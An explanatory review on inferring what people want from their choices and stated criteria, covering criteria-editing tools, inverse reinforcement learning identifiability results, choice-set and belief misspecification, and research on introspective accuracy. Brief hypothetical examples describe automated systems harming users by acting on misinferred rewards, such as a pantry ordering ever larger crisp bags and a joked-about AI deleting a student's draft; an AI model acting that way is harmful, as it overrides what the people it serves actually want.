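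Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting, a machine learning term for when a model matches its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. They recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any answers. This protects the experts' professional standards, but the dietitian would not have thought to forbid carb cycling without seeing an answer first. The developers in the EvalGen study wanted to see answers before writing criteria, which may have been right for their purposes, since they had no professional standard to protect.

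Neither study can distinguish criteria that people discovered from criteria that the examples gave them, because everyone doing a given task saw much the same material. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to different sets of examples. Suppose one group of flat-hunters views flats with balconies and another views flats with gardens. If both groups end up asking for outdoor space, the examples probably helped them discover something they already wanted, but if one group asks for balconies and the other for gardens, their lists reflect what they were shown more than what they already wanted. A tool could run a weaker test on one person by saving each version of her list and checking which best predicts her choices among options of a new kind.

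### Letting corrections change the weights

Editing a list of criteria helps little if the system keeps recommending the same flats. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a way to combine corrections with choices, using the ten named dimensions that a language model found for moral dilemmas and for films. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw three statements about themselves, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could move it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

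Each level corresponds to a number. For each dimension, the method averages the numbers the person approved across every appearance of that dimension, counting a removed statement as zero. If the flat-hunter sees "You love daylight" four times with a value of 2 and removes it once, her average is 1.5. Removing a statement therefore moves her average towards indifference, even if she removed it because she feels the opposite. People who could choose a level could record the opposite.

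The averages for all the dimensions, rescaled to match the size of the weights inferred from choices, form a profile θ̄. The method then looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

−Σ log(probability of each observed choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large when the weights make the person's choices unlikely. The second penalises large weights, which prevents the extreme certainty that maximum likelihood can produce from a few choices. The third penalises weights that are far from the person's edits. μ sets the strength of this third penalty, so the edits have no effect when μ is zero.

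A model with one weight, for daylight, and no second term shows the effect of μ. Her only choice is Q over P, and Q's daylight score is 0.6 higher. When μ is 1, the fitted weight is 2.13 if her edits put the weight at 2, and 0.28 if she has removed the statement every time, so that her edits put it at 0. When μ is 0.1, the fitted weights are 2.90 and 1.64, because the choice counts for more relative to the edits.

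Wojtowicz and colleagues compared this model with one that used the same dimensions and choices but ignored the edits. They also asked participants which model's summary of their preferences they liked better.

| Choices and type of edit | Participants | Change in held-out accuracy, percentage points | Preference for the edited summary (above 0 favours it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +0.47 |
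| Dilemmas, choose a level | 151 | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | 146 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Edits improved predictions in three of the four groups, though they helped less as the system had more choices to learn from. People preferred the edited summary in every group, including the film group whose affirmations and removals did not improve accuracy. That group also rated the edited model's prediction for a new pair of films as more accurate, although each person judged only one prediction from each model.

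One likely reason is that participants recognised their own edits. The summaries they saw came from a model with μ set at 2, which turned out to be too high. The accuracy figures come from a later analysis that used better values, usually between 0.01 and 1. With μ at 2, the summaries repeated much of what participants had just approved, so their approval is poor evidence that the summaries describe how they choose.

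The edits may also have predicted choices more accurately partly because they influenced them. Participants read the statements between choices, and someone who has just agreed that she prioritises moral integrity may choose accordingly on the next dilemma. Choices she made before seeing any statements would be a cleaner test.

### Checking and rewriting a list

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for people who want a language model to score hundreds of essays or patient records. The model compares them in pairs and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune merges the reasons into criteria, finds the scores that contradict the fewest verdicts, and summarises the result in rules, such as one that gives a high severity score to patients in respiratory distress.

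Users can correct the scores as well as the criteria. If a user drags an essay from 5 to 9, the tool fixes its score at 9 and recalculates the other scores to fit. Deleting a criterion also deletes every comparison in which the model cited it. When a user adds a criterion in the published algorithm, the model checks every record against it but makes no new comparisons, so the scores don't change until the user also writes a rule or moves a record.

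In a test with simulated feedback, rules improved Attune's scores more than examples did. Its scores for 86 invented casualties matched the experts' scores exactly 60% of the time without feedback, 63% with one correct example of each score, and 86% with written rules. For 500 student essays, the figures were 18%, 43% and 58%. However, the researchers produced these rules by hand, translating scoring guidelines supplied with the data into Attune's terms, and someone who is still working out what she wants has no such guidelines.

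Eight professionals, including a surgeon, a teaching assistant and people who work in law, then used Attune on tasks similar to their own work. They checked the criteria against a few records, and most added or deleted one or two. The surgeon added the patient's age, because blood loss is more dangerous for a child. After that, they rarely went back to the criteria and spent most of the session adjusting scores and rules.

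They trusted Attune quickly, and sometimes for a poor reason. Some added a criterion of their own, saw that it applied to none of the records, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete. But a criterion that applies to no record can't distinguish between records, so leaving it out does no harm, and its absence doesn't show whether the list is missing one that matters. Attune can find only the criteria that appear in the language model's comparisons of records, and Chopra and colleagues caution that the reasons in those comparisons may not be what caused the model's verdicts.

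Like the people in the InDecision pilot, these users wanted to change what criteria meant and how they combined. One tried to work out what the model counted under "Number of Relevant Examples", and several deleted criteria and added them again with new definitions. The teaching assistant wanted to score by points, for example adding two for a personal reflection and subtracting one for each grammatical error, which a weighted sum represents well. A weighted sum would misdescribe the surgeon's criteria, because the surgeon wanted nested conditions in which altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury.

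*iRULER* (Bai, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) gives more help with the wording. Users write a rubric, a table that describes several levels of quality for each criterion, and a language model uses it to score a piece of writing. The model also scores the rubric on whether its criteria suit the task, its levels are distinct and its language is clear. Users can click on one of these scores to ask why the rubric received it, why it wasn't higher, and how to raise it. Asking how to raise it produces a complete new rubric, which they can adopt with one click.

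In an experiment with 36 people, rubrics written with iRULER scored 86 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 and 78 for those written with two simpler forms of feedback. A language model scored the rubrics against the same standards that iRULER had coached people to meet, so the scores show how well the rubrics met those standards, not whether they captured what each writer valued. Two writing tutors confirmed that the model's scores for essays were reasonable, but nobody checked its scores for rubrics. People also didn't feel significantly more in control with iRULER than with the simpler forms of feedback.

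A separate trial with six people came closer to testing the rubrics against the writers' intentions. The participants wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and revised it about twice on average. One noticed that the criterion "organisation" was leading the model to correct grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another found it "incredibly valuable" to use a rubric immediately after writing it, because the flaws showed up at once, but found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the essay together. The flat-hunter may also find it exhausting if a tool asks her to question her criteria at every viewing.

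### When agreement is weak evidence

People may accept a suggested criterion because it sounds reasonable, because deleting it takes effort, or because they assume the system has noticed something they missed. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they never made, suggest that people can also be mistaken when they sincerely agree. Tools that write criteria well may make mistaken agreement more likely, since a fluent sentence about daylight is easier to accept than a daylight coefficient of 0.6.

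The more often a person accepts criteria that don't matter to them, the less an observer learns from each acceptance. Suppose the flat-hunter accepts 90% of the criteria that matter to her and 60% of those that don't. If a suggested criterion has a 0.50 probability of mattering, her acceptance raises that probability only to 0.60, while her rejection lowers it to 0.20. Because she accepts so readily, a system learns more from each rejection than from each acceptance.

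Researchers could measure how often a person accepts false criteria by mixing the criteria inferred from her choices with equally well-written ones inferred from a stranger's, leaving out any that her own choices also support. If she accepts the stranger's criteria almost as often as her own, her approval should be treated as weak evidence that the criteria are right. The studies of InDecision, EvalGen, Attune and iRULER did not include such a test, and participants in the weights-to-words experiments compared two summaries that both came from their own choices. A tool that runs this test should tell people afterwards which criteria were a stranger's, or they may keep false beliefs about themselves.

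A simpler safeguard is to ask for the person's own list first. Castañeda and colleagues raise the possibility that people should criticise their own criteria before the AI does. The flat-hunter might then write "high floor" before the system suggests daylight and quiet. The flats she likes have both, so those suggestions would be easy to agree with.

Predicting choices that the system hasn't seen is a stricter test of a suggested criterion than asking a flat-hunter what she thinks of the list, provided that the options separate that criterion from its rivals. For example, a choice between a bright ground-floor flat and a dark tenth-floor one separates daylight from height. But if she chose after reading the suggestion, a correct prediction doesn't show that she cared about daylight beforehand, because the suggestion may have led her to start looking for it. Researchers could test for this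 by showing the suggestion to a random half of a group of flat-hunters and later giving everyone the same choices. If the half who saw it choose bright flats more often, the suggestion has changed people's choices, and the system's accuracy will overstate how well it had inferred their original criteria.

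## What choices alone cannot establish

Even if nobody has influenced the flat-hunter and an observer can watch her choose between flats indefinitely, some doubts about what she wants will remain, because very different accounts of her predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value for it. In a city where every bright flat is quiet, the separate weights she gives to daylight and quiet are not identifiable, but adding a few bright, noisy flats would solve that. Other doubts come from what the observer assumes about her, and showing her different flats may not resolve them.

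### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell met this difficulty in an early paper on inferring rewards, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observer sees perfect behaviour and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. A large set of reward functions always does, a problem they called degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything. If no flat is worth anything to her, taking Q is as good as any other choice.

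Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. The rule of thumb is sensible, but it is the researchers' own assumption, and the person's choices provide no evidence for it.

Some of the other reward functions look perfectly reasonable:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
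|---|---|---|
| She goes to a viewing | 0 | 4 |
| She then takes the flat | 10 | 6 |
| She then leaves without it | 0 | −4 |

Under A, she cares only about getting a flat. Under B, she also enjoys viewings (worth 4) and dislikes going home empty-handed (worth −4). In both cases, a viewing that ends in a lease is worth 10 in total and one that ends without a lease is worth 0, so she would behave identically unless she cared when the rewards arrive. If software acts on the inferred reward but counts each later step at half its value, a viewing that ends without a lease is still worth 0 under A. Under B, it is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the software would fill her diary with viewings of flats she would never take.

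Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in a given environment in the same order. They do so when one can be turned into the other using only three kinds of change: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding amounts that cancel along the way (as in the table), and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

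Different kinds of data can narrow the possibilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A discount factor sets how much less later rewards count. The flat-hunter might provide such data by searching once in a hurry and once at leisure, if her tastes stayed the same. But the proof also assumes that the observer knows the rule that turns her rewards into choices.

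### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that assumption. They describe a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and which includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy π, a full account of what the person would do in every situation:

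π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching the person longer would add nothing. The observer's task is to split π into a planner and a reward.

Imagine a simplified flat-hunter who always takes the brighter flat. All of these accounts fit her:

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Daylight | She picks the flat that gives her the most of what she wants |
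| Darkness | She picks the flat that gives her the least of what she wants |
| Nothing | She picks the brighter flat whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She picks the action that gives her the most of what she wants |

A person's choice of the brighter flat rules out no reward function, because a planner that picks that flat whatever she wants is compatible with all of them, including one for low rent or red front doors.

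Scientists meet a similar problem whenever they draw a line through a set of points, since infinitely many curves also pass through them. They usually prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it would help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

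1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes a very short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build some of the strange pairs with a few more lines of code. For instance, the reward is zero and the planner follows π regardless. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
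3. Anyone who has the correct pair can put a minus sign in front of both parts. The planner −p does whatever p would do with the opposite reward, so −p applied to −R gives π again. A perfect maximiser of a reward and a perfect minimiser of its negative act alike, and two minus signs hardly lengthen the program.

The observer therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether the flat-hunter wants daylight or darkness. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct account of a real person is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to include how she is irrational, and by how much. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would contain many facts of that kind. People also disagree about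 which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them, so their judgements contain information that isn't in the behaviour. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an observer who prefers simpler accounts would favour a false one, in which the flat-hunter wants nothing.

### How far the argument reaches

The claim about the length of the correct account is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes pages. The argument needs a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as taking a negative are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The point about minus signs is harder to dismiss, since a language that made them long to write would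 look rigged.

Despite this argument, choices still count as evidence if the observer assumes that she tends to take what she likes better. Under the logit rule, the daylight weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at scale 5 gave her a 0.77 probability of picking Q over P. Weights of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.2 at scale −5 give exactly the same probability, because the minus signs cancel. If the observer starts by considering these two accounts equally likely, they will still be equally likely after a million choices. The earlier calculations avoided this problem only because they required the scale to be positive, which is the same assumption in mathematical form.

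Most people would accept this assumption, but they did not learn it by watching others choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

The problem doesn't matter for forecasting, since all the accounts in the table predict the same choices. But a system that chose a flat for her using a reward function with the wrong sign would pick the darkest one it could find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the system does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss.

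Evidence about how a person reasons might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

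If Alice were a computer program, an observer could settle the matter by reading its code, as long as the variable labelled as Bob's chance of winning really represented that chance. If Alice is human, the observer could wait for a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but would then have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

An observer who assumes that she tends to take the better flat can still be wrong about her criteria, because the observer needs a more detailed rule and real people won't follow it exactly. Skalse and Abate ask how far a person can depart from the assumed rule before an observer with unlimited data draws the wrong conclusion.

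If the observer assumes that a person always takes the best available action, any departure from that behavior can lead to wrong conclusions about her preferences. An observer who instead assumes the noisy rule, which is the logit applied to an action's long-run value, still identifies her best actions if she takes them more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. But that observer gets her whole ranking right only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the logit's scale.

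For example, suppose she likes a flat by the park best, then one by the station, then one above a bar. The bar flat has wonderful photographs, so she picks the park flat 50% of the time, the bar flat 30% and the station flat 20%. An observer who uses the logit rule correctly concludes that she likes the park flat best. But if somebody else rents the park flat, the observer will recommend the bar flat, even though she prefers the station flat.

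The result also holds only if the model is flexible enough to reproduce her behaviour exactly. It does not apply to the earlier case of the person who mildly preferred A to both B and C, because no single set of strengths could fit all three comparisons.

Mistakes about time and expectations are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard rules is safe if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for what each action leads to. In the earlier example, the flat-hunter would probably turn down the agent's one-day offer of P because she saw a 75% chance of a flat like Q the next day. Suppose the observer knows what P and Q are worth to her, but wrongly believes that she put the chance at 25%. To explain how often she refuses, the observer must infer that her present room is worth 0.46 to her, when it is actually worth 0.10. P is worth 0.40, so the observer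 concludes that she would rather stay in her room than live in P. Seeing her refuse more often would only make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Under these theorems, an inferred reward is correct only if it gives exactly the right best actions or exactly the right ranking. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct answer, but they leave the size of the error to later work. They also note that strong limits on the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if only one event in the sequence carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which behaviour is best.

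Irrationality can even make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simple environment with a dangerous hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they value more. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which does show it. Similarly, a flat-hunter who overrates her chances may apply for the flat she loves, while a realistic one applies only where she might succeed. But an observer who mistakes the optimist for a realist will misread her applications.

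### The flat she never saw

The observer also needs to know which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that they like bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

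The same can happen with flats. Suppose an agent shows the flat-hunter P and a second flat that is identical except for a higher rent, which lowers its rent score from 0.5 to 0.1. As with the earlier question about rent, her choice between them can't show whether commute or daylight matters most to her, so the probability of the daylight hypothesis should stay at 0.50. But Q, the bright flat, was also on the agent's website, and the observer assumes that she saw it. If she takes P, the observer counts Q as a flat she rejected, and the probability of the daylight hypothesis falls to 0.28. It would fall by the same amount if she took the more expensive flat. After five such choices, the observer would be 99% sure that commute matters most to her, even though none of the choices contained any information about that.

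Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind with simulated people and robots on grids with patches of lava. The person showed a route, and the robot inferred what the person wanted from the routes it assumed were available. The researchers measured how much worse the robot then did than one given the correct set of options. The typical mistake did no harm, because the robot still found the same best route. If the best route was in both the real and assumed sets of options, the average loss was also close to zero, and some mistakes helped by making the robot more confident in the right answer.

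The average loss rose to 0.23 when the robot's list included every route the person could take, but the best route on it was one the person could not take. The loss rose to 2.06 when the best route was again unavailable to the person and the list also left out some of the available routes. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. If the robot's list contained that route and many better ones, the robot concluded that the person liked long routes through lava.

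Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few, because the worst mistakes occur only when the observer's list leaves out real options. This would not have helped the flat-hunter's observer, whose mistake was to include a flat the hunter never saw. Their simulations mostly drew option sets at random, whereas real people overlook flats for particular reasons, such as a dull photograph or a place on the fourth page of results. For online choices, a simple precaution is to record which listings a person opened, although opening a listing doesn't mean reading it.

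### Tastes and beliefs

She may know little about a flat even after seeing it. In a weighted sum, the effect of daylight on her choice is the weight she gives it times the difference in daylight she believes there is between the flats. A weight of 0.6 and a believed difference of 0.2 have the same effect as a weight of 0.2 and a believed difference of 0.6, because both give 0.12. A woman who loves light but thinks two flats are about equally bright will therefore choose like one who hardly cares about light but thinks the flats differ greatly.

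Chicago Booth Review's *How to Decipher What Online Shoppers Value* (2026) reports research by Jason Abaluck, Giovanni Compiani and Fan Zhang in which 196 people each made 20 choices from sets of three e-books, some of them discounted. For five of the choices, everyone could see the discounts, and people responded to the final price whether or not it included a discount. For the other 15, they had to give up part of a $15 credit to see a discount, and they responded less to discounts than to the listed price. They valued a dollar the same as before, but many had not looked at the discounts. A researcher using a standard model, which assumes that shoppers know everything, would conclude that they cared less about discounts than about prices.

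The researchers found the same problem in the hotel choices of more than 54,000 travellers on Expedia, a booking website. Travellers could see prices and star ratings but had to click to learn a hotel's location. The standard approach underestimated how much location mattered to them. If a letting website showed street noise levels only after a click, an observer could likewise wrongly conclude that a flat-hunter who never clicked didn't mind noise.

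One new method doesn't require knowing how each person searched. It uses differences in how strongly buyers respond to a feature to isolate the choices of people who behave as if they were fully informed. This gives better estimates for a large market but requires many buyers to compare. Someone studying a single flat-hunter would do better to tell her how noisy each flat is and see whether her choice changes.

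### What two-way comparisons miss

Psychologists and economists often describe a population with a random utility model, in which each option's value varies from person to person and everyone picks the option worth most to them. Nadis (2026), in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, traces these models to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and says researchers have mostly fitted them to choices between two options. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that data from such two-option choices can't show which preferences go together.

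Suppose renters in two cities rank a bright loft, a bright attic and a flat near the station.

| Ranking, best first | Share of renters in city 1 | Share of renters in city 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loft, attic, station | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Attic, loft, station | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Station, loft, attic | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Station, attic, loft | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Loft, station, attic | 1/6 | 0 |
| Attic, station, loft | 1/6 | 0 |

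In city 2, anyone who prefers one of the bright flats to the station flat also prefers the other bright flat to it, while in city 1 the two preferences are less closely connected. Yet renters in both cities split evenly over every pair, so a survey that offered two flats at a time would give the same results in both cities, however many people answered. When all three flats are on offer, a third of renters in city 1 choose the station flat, compared with half in city 2.

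The difference matters once someone rents the attic. In city 2, everyone else who wanted it will turn to the loft, while in city 1 half of them will turn to the station flat. The ordinary logit model can't represent city 2, because it assumes that adding or removing an option never changes the relative popularity of the others.

The proof concerns the probit model, in which people's values for the options follow a joint normal distribution. If every option has the same average value, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that infinitely many models also fit the choices between pairs when the averages differ, but that choices from sets of three are enough to determine the averages and the correlations. People needn't give a full ranking, because the share who hold each ranking can be calculated from these choices. For example, the share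 who rank the loft above the attic and the attic above the station flat equals the share who prefer the attic to the station flat, minus the share who pick the attic from all three.

The theorem covers only the share of people who choose each option in each pair. If the same renter compared all three pairs and her tastes held steady, her answers would rank the options, and researchers could see the correlations again. The gap is therefore most serious when each person answers once, or when researchers pool everyone's answers. It affects the flat-hunter if a system that has seen few of her choices guesses the rest from what similar people like.

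Adding a third option may also reveal which options one person would prefer on deliberation. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models someone whose impulsive and deliberate sides both influence every choice, so how often they pick one option over another doesn't show which they would rank higher on deliberation. In this model, adding another option always improves the relative odds of the best one, so an observer can work out the deliberate ranking from how those odds change. That inference depends on the model being right about how the two sides interact.

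### Adding a model of the mind

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) accepts that behaviour doesn't reveal preferences directly and argues for studying the connection between them. It gives the example of a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist crisps, and used to manage this by buying only small bags. The pantry detects how quickly the crisps run out and orders bigger bags. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to.

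Kleinberg et al. call a task an inversion problem if its goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure. A submarine's sonar records only how long sound takes to return, but physics lets the crew turn those times into distances. Kleinberg et al. want to use psychology in the same way, to infer mental states from behaviour, and they warn that "more data alone are not a solution."

In an audit of Facebook, for example, the algorithm that orders users' feeds ranked some friends' posts lower. In the United States these were posts by friends of another race, and in India they were posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. In a survey, users said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends from their own group. Kleinberg et al. attribute the gap to users' automatic behaviour while scrolling. The survey alone would be weak support for this, since people may not admit to a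 bias. But Facebook's friend suggestions, which users consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two differ, the quick behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. Companies could also survey a small sample of users about what they want and apply what they learn to everyone else. Both suggestions add the assumption that people's deliberate preferences are the ones that count. Comparing quick and slow behaviour also requires a mathematical model of how bias shrinks as people slow down, because even the slowest behaviour in the data may be partly automatic.

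Kleinberg et al. admit that the formal methods mostly don't exist yet, but they think partial success would still be useful. Even a pantry designed to allow for its owner's possible mixed feelings about crisps would be an improvement. Search engines already allow for people's habit of clicking on results near the top of the page.

### Learning the biases from data

Another possibility is to learn a person's biases instead of specifying them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumed the wrong bias, such as a strong preference for immediate rewards, might decide that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues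 joke that an AI system might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out learning a person's biases and rewards from behaviour without any assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans fairly well. For example, an observer who knows that the flat-hunter wants only the cheapest train ticket might watch her buy tickets, learn what kinds of mistake she makes, and allow for them when she looks at flats. This would fail if she were careful with tickets but impulsive about flats.

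The researchers tested the idea on simulated agents that moved through mazes containing rewards. The twelve kinds of agent included short-sighted, overconfident and randomly erring ones. A neural network learned how each agent planned. They then measured how much of the possible reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred reward perfectly.

| How the researchers modelled the agent's planning | Average share of the possible reward |
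|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with rewards known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The model with no starting point recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted the agents' moves best. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves in mazes with the same rewards but new walls, compared with 63.6% for the model that started from near-perfect planning. High held-out accuracy, even in new surroundings, therefore doesn't show that a model has found what someone wants.

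Learning the biases also reduced the reward recovered, because the neural network only approximated planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning method, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from perfect agents, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. But the same method recovered only 8.7% from agents that planned well and made random errors. An exact model of how someone decides works best if it is correct, but an incorrect one can do worse than a rough model learned from data. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how consistent people's biases are across tasks.

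### Modest assumptions about rationality

For many everyday choices, it may be enough to assume that people usually take what they like better when they know what is on offer. This rules out the flat-hunter who wants darkness and always fails to get it. It also rules out the one who has no preferences, provided we assume that people choose at random between flats they like equally. Skalse and Abate's result implies that an observer who knows a flat-hunter's options and expectations could then identify her favourite flat without knowing exactly how her mistakes arise.

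But the assumption fails for the owner of the pantry, who nearly always eats the crisps when they are within reach. An observer could apply the assumption only to choices in the shop, where the owner used to buy small bags, and treat what happens at home as a lapse. This protects the owner's diet, but the observer has decided which choices show what the owner really wants. Someone who thinks the owner is too strict could make the opposite decision from the same records.

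Giving more weight to the choices the flat-hunter makes after visiting both flats involves a similar decision. Those choices are probably better informed, but she may talk herself out of a flat she would have loved. Asking her which choices she stands by could help, if she knows her own reasons well enough to answer.

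## How accurately people report their own criteria

The flat-hunter can say which of her choices she stands by only if she knows why she made them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people know their reasons. In some experiments, people sincerely gave explanations that couldn't have been right, but a large recent study found that people reported the weights behind their choices more accurately than nearly every expert had predicted. The accuracy researchers find depends a lot on what they ask about and how they let people answer.

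### Explanations that miss the cause

The best-known sceptics, the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone said it could not have mattered when the experimenters asked about it directly.

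Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain why they chose a product by drawing on general ideas about what makes a product good, much as they would explain a stranger's choice. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking students to judge a job applicant from her file. The researchers varied details between students, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at an interview. The students' reports of how much each detail had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had never judged the applicant. The reports bore little relation to the details' actual influence, except when the students rated her intelligence.

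Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the participants had little chance of getting such questions right. Each student read one version of the file and each shopper chose once, so only the experimenters, who compared many people, could see the effect of a detail or a position. Someone who chooses between flats a hundred times has a better chance of noticing how daylight affects her choices. The stockings experiment is still good evidence that people can be unaware of an influence and deny it when somebody names it.

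People can give reasons for a choice they didn't make. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at once about 13% of the time, and about a quarter of the time by the most generous count. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

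Earrings can't have been his reason for choosing a woman without them. But this doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody swaps the photographs. He may well like earrings, and may have been honestly describing what appealed to him about the photograph in his hand. Faces are also hard to describe, and his answer had no consequences.

The researchers found few differences between the reasons people gave for swapped faces and those they gave for faces they had chosen, which is the more worrying result for anyone who collects explanations. If a flat-finding tool mixed up its records and asked the flat-hunter why she had picked P when she hadn't, she might give a fluent answer about the commute, and nobody would notice the error.

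### Stated weights and fitted weights

Neither of these experiments measured how much weight people gave each criterion, but researchers studying professional judgment had been measuring this since the 1960s. They asked stockbrokers or clinical psychologists, for example, to judge dozens of cases described by the same few facts, and fitted a weighted sum to the judgments. They then asked the judges to divide 100 points among the facts by importance. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971 and concluded that judges had poor insight into their own weights. The judges tended to overstate how much they used minor facts and understate their reliance on a few major ones.

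Asking people to divide points among criteria may be a poor way to find out what they know about their own weights. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found around 1990 that many students whose stated weights looked inaccurate could still pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from a set that included other people's.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), raise a different objection, that the older studies assumed everyone uses a weighted sum. Suppose the flat-hunter considers only which flat is brighter and which is cheaper, not by how much, and counts the two advantages equally. If the flats she sees always differ by 0.1 in daylight and by 0.4 in rent, a weighted sum has to give daylight four times the weight of rent to reproduce her choices. When she correctly says that she counts the two equally, the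 analyst wrongly concludes that she lacks insight.

Morris and colleagues therefore worked out which rule each person used before checking what the person said. They considered the weighted sum and three shortcuts, which people can combine: going by a single attribute, weighting every relevant attribute equally, and noting only which option is better on each attribute. The full weighted sum was the best fit for only about 40% of people.

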